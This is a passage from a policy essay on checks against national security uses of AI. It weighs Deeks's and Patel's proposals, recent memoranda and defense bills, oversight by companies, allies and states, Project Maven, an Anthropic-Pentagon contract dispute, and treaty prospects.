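She also suggests an expert oversight board, perhaps modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch that can see classified information. Patel considers this kind of oversight critical and notes that the board has already reported on facial recognition at airports, but says it would need a much broader mission and more resources to cover national security AI. The board has also proved easy to disable. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with one member and no quorum.

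Finally, Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use AI. The military would explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions and how it keeps predictive algorithms within international law. It might also describe how it tests its data and trains people not to defer to a machine. Patel warns that such statements could be boilerplate, and is not optimistic because the agencies tend to be secretive. The public learns little from a promise to test every system carefully unless the agency also publishes some results.

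Patel therefore asks for more specific disclosures. Agencies could publish unclassified summaries of their inventories of high-impact AI. Congress could require the government to review important FISC opinions on AI for release, as it already does for opinions that interpret surveillance law in new ways. The released surveillance opinions, though partly redacted, have let outsiders learn how some secret programs work and whether agencies obeyed the court, which is good evidence that the government can disclose more about classified programs than it usually says it can.

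Patel also wants Congress to protect the people who do internal oversight. Privacy and civil liberties offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need, and the Trump administration has cut oversight staff. Congress could set minimum staffing levels, tie the offices' funding to their agency's spending on AI and have them report directly to the relevant committees. Patel is less certain about chief AI officers, who must both promote AI and make sure it is safe. Separating these jobs would remove the conflict but might leave the safety staff out of operational decisions.

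### The rules in late 2026

The inventories that Patel hoped to open to the public came from a National Security Memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024. The memorandum required agencies to list their national security AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety every year, and oversight officials to write annual reports, with public versions where practicable.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and told them to keep it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. Because the civilian rules include inventories, the new policy could bring inventories back. He also ordered a classified annex. The 90-day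 deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether officials met it.

Observers disagree about the new memorandum. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of professing respect for constitutional rights without protecting them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees signs that the administration has become more cautious. Either way, the change supports Deeks's case for a statute, because one president created the inventory rule and the next removed it without a vote in Congress.

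The main public rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Deeks cites the directive as an example of the transparency she wants. Patel objects that it doesn't define "appropriate," specify who decides what is appropriate, or settle who would answer for a violation of the laws of war. Trump's memorandum also ordered the directive updated within 90 days.

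Congress has enacted some reporting and testing duties, but it has not passed the framework statute or created the joint committee that Deeks proposes. The fiscal 2024 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also declares that AI should not compromise the principle that humans carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but this is a statement of policy, not a ban.

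The fiscal 2026 act requires intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, including its safety and lawfulness, and to develop tests for the publicly available models they use. Tech Policy Press' *The Good Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* calls this framework "threadbare" beside the Biden administration's guidance, which specified the risks agencies had to reduce. The law has become more important because Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its guidance.

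### Bills before Congress

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, a 2026 bill, is close to Deeks's model. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the bill would require senior Pentagon leaders to approve "high-consequence" uses, such as lethal targeting and cyber operations, and notify Congress. Fully autonomous weapons would need a joint resolution of Congress. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, asked what the approval requirement would achieve if an undersecretary who strongly favors military AI could give the approval. This is a good argument for Deeks's first choice, requiring the president's own signature, although a president can favor military AI just as strongly.

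The annual defense bill for fiscal 2027 has a better chance of becoming law. Just Security described the House and Senate versions in July 2026. The Senate version would create a repository of AI failures, require realistic testing and train operators to question a system's output. It would also ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, from conducting certain domestic surveillance and from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The House version would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to software that supports or recommends decisions about force, which would cover tools like the Army's hypothetical one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a defense analyst who called the extension to mission planning a "big change." Both versions were still pending in July, and the two chambers typically pass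 a compromise in December or January.

The Senate's bans complicate Deeks's assumption that Congress will agree more easily on procedure. They match those in a short bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, who saw its expected inclusion in the main text as a sign of bipartisan agreement. The Senate even dropped a waiver that Slotkin had included. Narrow bans on frightening uses may be easier to pass than a procedure that covers everyday targeting software and adds work for every agency. None of the provisions that Just Security describes would require the president's approval for a high-risk tool. In her March lecture, Deeks predicted that Congress would keep taking small steps unless a major crisis prompted a larger one.

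## Companies, allies, states and treaties as further checks

Deeks argues that technology companies, foreign allies, and states and cities can also check the executive branch, even when Congress does little, because they already see some classified information. She developed this theory in *Secrecy Surrogates*, which concerns cyberattacks, election interference and terrorism rather than AI.

According to Deeks, foreign cyber threats forced the government to share its secrets more widely. Federal officials can handle spying on federal computers themselves. But North Korea wiped out 70 percent of Sony Pictures' computer capabilities, Iran attacked the controls of a dam in New York, and Russia probed election systems in all 50 states. The federal government doesn't run these systems, so it has to share some of what it knows with the people who do. It gives company executives temporary security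 clearances, some for a single day.

The people who receive these secrets often know more about the subject than a judge or a member of Congress. They can refuse to help, which gives officials a reason to answer their questions. They can also object in private, whereas a leaker has to reveal a secret to challenge it.

In Deeks's account, companies, state officials and allied intelligence services have selfish reasons to ask whether American intelligence is accurate and whether an operation is legal. A cybersecurity company that relies on bad intelligence will fail to protect its customers. Voters may punish state officials if voting machines fail. An allied intelligence service may have to defend itself in court if it helps with an illegal operation.

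### The record before AI

Deeks's clearest example of a company checking the legality of a secret program is the telecommunications company Qwest. Before the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency asked Qwest for access to its fiber-optic networks, and Qwest objected because officials had no court order. Even after the attacks, it insisted on a warrant before it would hand over phone records.

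Companies can also check the government's facts. In September 2020 Microsoft reported that Russian military intelligence was hacking campaign staff in both parties, while China was concentrating on Joe Biden's staff. The report was awkward for the Trump administration, which had said that China wanted Biden to win and was the bigger threat to the election. Microsoft has also informed Congress by accident. Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said he first learned of Russian attacks on three Senate campaigns when a Microsoft representative mentioned them at a conference.

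Allies have set conditions on their help to the United States. Britain would share certain intelligence for American detention operations in Iraq only if it received assurances of humane treatment. Germany refused to provide intelligence that would let the United States use lethal force against German nationals. Deeks explains that allied governments worry about leaks, lawsuits and their own parliaments, and that they may be partly responsible under international law for an unlawful joint operation. According to Carnegie Mellon University, she acknowledged in her March 2026 lecture that foreign governments may at first seem a counterintuitive check.

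The evidence for states and cities is weaker. Deeks takes one example from the legal scholar Matthew Waxman. After September 11, the Justice Department wanted local police to help it question immigrants, but some police resisted because they wanted to protect their relationships with Muslim communities. Deeks concedes that there are few public examples of states or cities challenging secret federal work on elections or cyberattacks. Since they have publicly disagreed with the federal government about cyber policy, she infers that they probably do so in private too, which is plausible but impossible for outsiders to check.

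### Why the check can disappear

This influence depends on the executive branch needing help. Deeks calls the relationship "opportunistic" and expects the surrogates' influence to fade if they become less useful or the government's priorities change. Congress and the courts, by contrast, have powers that don't depend on being useful to the executive. The executive also decides which secrets to share, so it can hide a questionable program from anyone likely to object.

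The surrogates may also have reasons to stay quiet. Companies may get early warning of attacks only if they cooperate with the government. Some company officials used to work in intelligence and may trust their old colleagues too much. An ally might notice an American mistake about a terrorist cell and say nothing, because the mistake will lead the United States to detain someone the ally dislikes.

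Deeks also considers the legal scholar Neal Katyal's objection that similar outside checks are unpredictable. On this view, the surrogates resemble inspectors at the end of a factory line, who may catch a defective product but do nothing to improve the machinery. Deeks replies that officials, unlike machines, can anticipate an inspection and prepare for it. This seems right when officials expect to share a program with outsiders, but the prospect of inspection gives them no reason to be careful with a program they intend to keep to themselves.

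In *Can Tech Companies and Local Governments Mitigate Abuses of Government Secrecy?* (2020), a short version of the argument, Deeks calls the surrogates "only a partial fix." In the longer article, she describes her conclusions as tentative because so little unclassified evidence exists. Qwest's refusal became public, but many other refusals may not have, and there were probably many more cases in which a company complied.

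Deeks wants the surrogates to press the government on legality, competence and accountability. She is wary of letting them check its policy choices, because they have no democratic duty to the American public, but she admits it may be impossible to stop them from doing so.

### Extending the theory to AI

In her Just Security essay, Deeks argues that hearing from outsiders with different missions and perspectives helps counter the biases of security officials. An ally could provide this check without special knowledge of neural networks. Suppose the United States asks Germany for phone records to feed into targeting software. German officials could ask how often the software is wrong and whether it will select German nationals, and they could withhold the records until they get an answer.

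The ally would have the most leverage before it shared any records. If American engineers have already used the records to train a model, the ally can stop sending new ones, but it can't easily remove the old ones' influence or find out what the model learned from them. Conditions worked for detention in Iraq, where British officials could ask what had happened to a particular prisoner, but they would be harder to enforce on records used for training.

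States and cities could also withhold camera footage or license records from a federal AI program they considered unlawful. Their refusal would matter most when the federal government had no other source. It would accomplish little if the government could buy similar data from a private company.

The public may also have some indirect influence, because agencies use commercial models. Millions of customers and many independent researchers use the public versions. When they find a flaw and the company fixes it, an agency that runs the same model may get a better product without telling anyone what it uses the model for. But a model that writes reliable code for the public may still do badly at interpreting intercepted messages, and nobody outside government can test it on that task with the real data. The public also has no such influence over software that a contractor builds only for the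 military.

People can object more directly when they learn of a plan in time. Patel notes that the book includes two cases where public pushback led agencies to change their plans. A 2018 reversal at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shows both the power and the limits of such pressure. ICE had wanted software to monitor the social media of visa applicants and holders and to gauge whether they would be "positively contributing" members of society. Human Rights Watch's *US Immigration Officials Pull Plug on High-Tech 'Extreme Vetting'* (2018) reported that the agency had dropped its requirement for machine learning and other automated prediction.

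But ICE did not give up the vetting. Sharma (2019) describes how the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, turned the request for technology into a contract for labor and, a few months later, awarded the $113 million contract to General Dynamics. Public anger changed the method but left much of the policy in place. In Deeks's terms this might still count as progress, since it is easier to ask a human analyst for reasons, but it would probably not satisfy someone who objected to the surveillance itself.

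### Google leaves Project Maven

The best-known case of a technology company withdrawing from military AI is Google's June 2018 decision not to renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage program, after the work upset many of its employees. In early 2019, Microsoft employees petitioned their chief executive to cancel a contract to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets.

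Deeks cited both episodes in 2020 as signs that companies might be growing more willing to challenge military and intelligence work, partly because their employees demanded it. She had reason to find this encouraging, since one would expect contractors, which have the most to lose, to be especially reluctant to criticize the government.

After Google left Maven, the Pentagon continued the program with other suppliers. Google's employees had changed what their company did, which may have been all that many of them wanted, but Google could hardly monitor the program after leaving. Leaving is therefore a poor way to perform the role Deeks has in mind for her surrogates, who are useful because they stay involved, keep their access and ask difficult questions.

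### Patel's doubts about companies

Patel doubts that technology companies would constrain the government at all. She notes that Deeks's own book says their involvement "exacerbate[s]" the double black box. A company may be careless or untruthful about its training data, exaggerate how well its system works, unintentionally build in biases, or refuse to show the government its data and algorithms. Patel adds that AI companies have urged the government to adopt AI as a national security imperative and have often warned that regulation would hamper innovation.

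Her objection is stronger against AI companies than against the companies in Deeks's earlier article. A cybersecurity company that receives a government warning is a consumer of intelligence, so it benefits from finding errors in the warning. An AI company that sells the government a model is the producer, and it may lose the sale if it points out that the model often misidentifies buildings. Much of the theory relies on companies having an incentive to demand accuracy, but AI companies can easily have an incentive to hide mistakes instead.

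Concern for its reputation might still make a company more honest, since the failure of a military system could frighten the company's other customers. But secrecy makes those customers less likely to hear about the failure. Competitors may be better critics, because they have the expertise to find faults in a rival's product and a financial reason to report them. An agency could let rival companies' cleared engineers test one another's systems, although the companies would probably resist.

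AI companies may be poor judges of their own models' competence, but they have a better incentive to object to how the government uses those models. They may fear a scandal, lawsuits or the loss of valuable employees. Google, for example, faced employee protests and resignations over its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. A company may therefore be willing to refuse a use that it considers dangerous or wrong.

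### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over the terms of their contract. Anthropic wanted to keep limits ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use." The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the dispute went to court. The label usually suggests a different kind of danger. When Deeks wrote about supply-chain threats in 2020, she meant foreign adversaries slipping counterfeit or malicious parts into American weapons and intelligence systems.

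There is a serious democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters elect the president and Congress but not Anthropic, so a supplier that forbids a lawful use is replacing the elected government's policy with its own. Commanders also need to know that a tool will be available during a war, and they can't plan an operation around a company's interpretation of a contract. Deeks's theory partly supports this argument, since she is wary of surrogates that check policy as well as legality and competence.

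One argument for Anthropic's limits is that requiring uses to be "lawful" may be too weak a check. In secret programs, executive branch lawyers usually decide what the law allows, and a court may never review their answer. After September 11, such lawyers concluded that harsh interrogation was lawful. The law may also be out of date if legislators wrote it before software could search and combine information about millions of people. In the case of autonomous weapons, a developer may also know that its model isn't reliable enough to select targets without human supervision. On this view, Anthropic was doing what Deeks wants a surrogate to do.

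The limits combined a judgment about competence, a worry about legality and a policy preference, and Deeks's distinction doesn't separate them cleanly. The distinction works best when a company can point to a specific law or a measured failure. Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons would fit her theory well if it rested on error rates, but less well if Anthropic would have refused even with weapons that made errors less often than soldiers.

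The dispute also counts against the strongest reading of Patel's objection, since an AI company was willing to risk losing a large customer to restrict that customer. But it confirms Deeks's warning that a company can act as a check only while the government needs it. The Pentagon had alternatives, such as the version of Grok it used in the Iran war. *Secrecy Surrogates* notes that a difficult company might miss out on early warnings about threats. A supply-chain-risk designation is a much harsher penalty, and other companies will have noticed it.

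Even if Anthropic had secured every limit it sought, those limits would have ruled out two kinds of use but opened neither of Deeks's black boxes. A contract can forbid mass surveillance, but if an agency runs the model on classified networks, the company may not be able to tell whether the agency is complying. The limits also would not have made it easier to understand why the model produces a given output.

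These weaknesses support the view that Congress should set the rules. A statute would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't escape it by changing vendors, and new management at Anthropic couldn't negotiate it away. It would also address the complaint that nobody elected the company. The Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill contains similar restrictions. A company can still help by publicly refusing certain uses, as Anthropic did, because legislators then learn which powers the executive branch wants to keep.

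### Why a treaty is unlikely soon

An international agreement could in principle restrain both the United States and its rivals, which would weaken the argument that American caution gives China an advantage. In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023), Deeks calls approaches based on nuclear arms control "deeply flawed." She expects rules for AI to develop more like those for hostile cyber operations, where governments have found it very difficult to agree globally on what is acceptable.

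The comparison with cyber operations is persuasive partly because a treaty on AI would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but software is easy to copy and hide, and the same model might both summarize reports and rank targets. Both of Deeks's boxes would hinder inspectors. A country won't want to show a rival its classified systems, and an inspector who did get to examine one couldn't tell from its parameters how it would behave in a war.

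Deeks expects that, unless there is an international crisis, most of the work on norms will happen inside individual countries, at least in the near term, with modest progress in discussions among close allies. Small groups of like-minded states would build tools that fit their own values and respond to their adversaries' misuse of AI with sanctions, criminal prosecutions, espionage and covert action. This forecast may be realistic, but espionage and covert action would add to the activity that the public can't see.

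Cyber policy also offers an example of how states and cities might act as a check. Several of them signed the Paris Call, an international declaration meant to make cyberspace safer, after the Trump administration rejected it. Deeks says one aim was to press the federal government to work with other countries on stricter rules. The signatures could not bind the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, so their value was mostly political.

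Patel thinks Deeks is probably right to be skeptical about a transnational agreement. The United States has firmly opposed international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons, and even the countries that favor a ban have made only vague commitments. But Patel argues that norms often take decades to establish. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The General Assembly approved the text of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1966, and it came into force in 1976, once enough countries had joined. Patel sees the campaign against "killer robots," the summits on AI safety and the UN's consultations on autonomous weapons as the early stages of a similar process.

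Patel and Deeks disagree less than it may seem, because Deeks's forecast is mainly about the near term. The human rights example shows that a vague declaration can lead to a binding treaty, but also that this can take twenty-eight years. An AI treaty that took that long would have to govern systems its first negotiators could not have foreseen.

The talks between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026 fit Deeks's forecast fairly well. The American side announced an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included it. Patel could reasonably answer that rivals have to start somewhere, and that Deeks had placed more hope in close allies than in adversaries. Still, legislators, judges and allies can do very little to hold either government to an unwritten promise. To put it in writing, the two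 governments would at least have to define involvement and decide whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds is involved enough.
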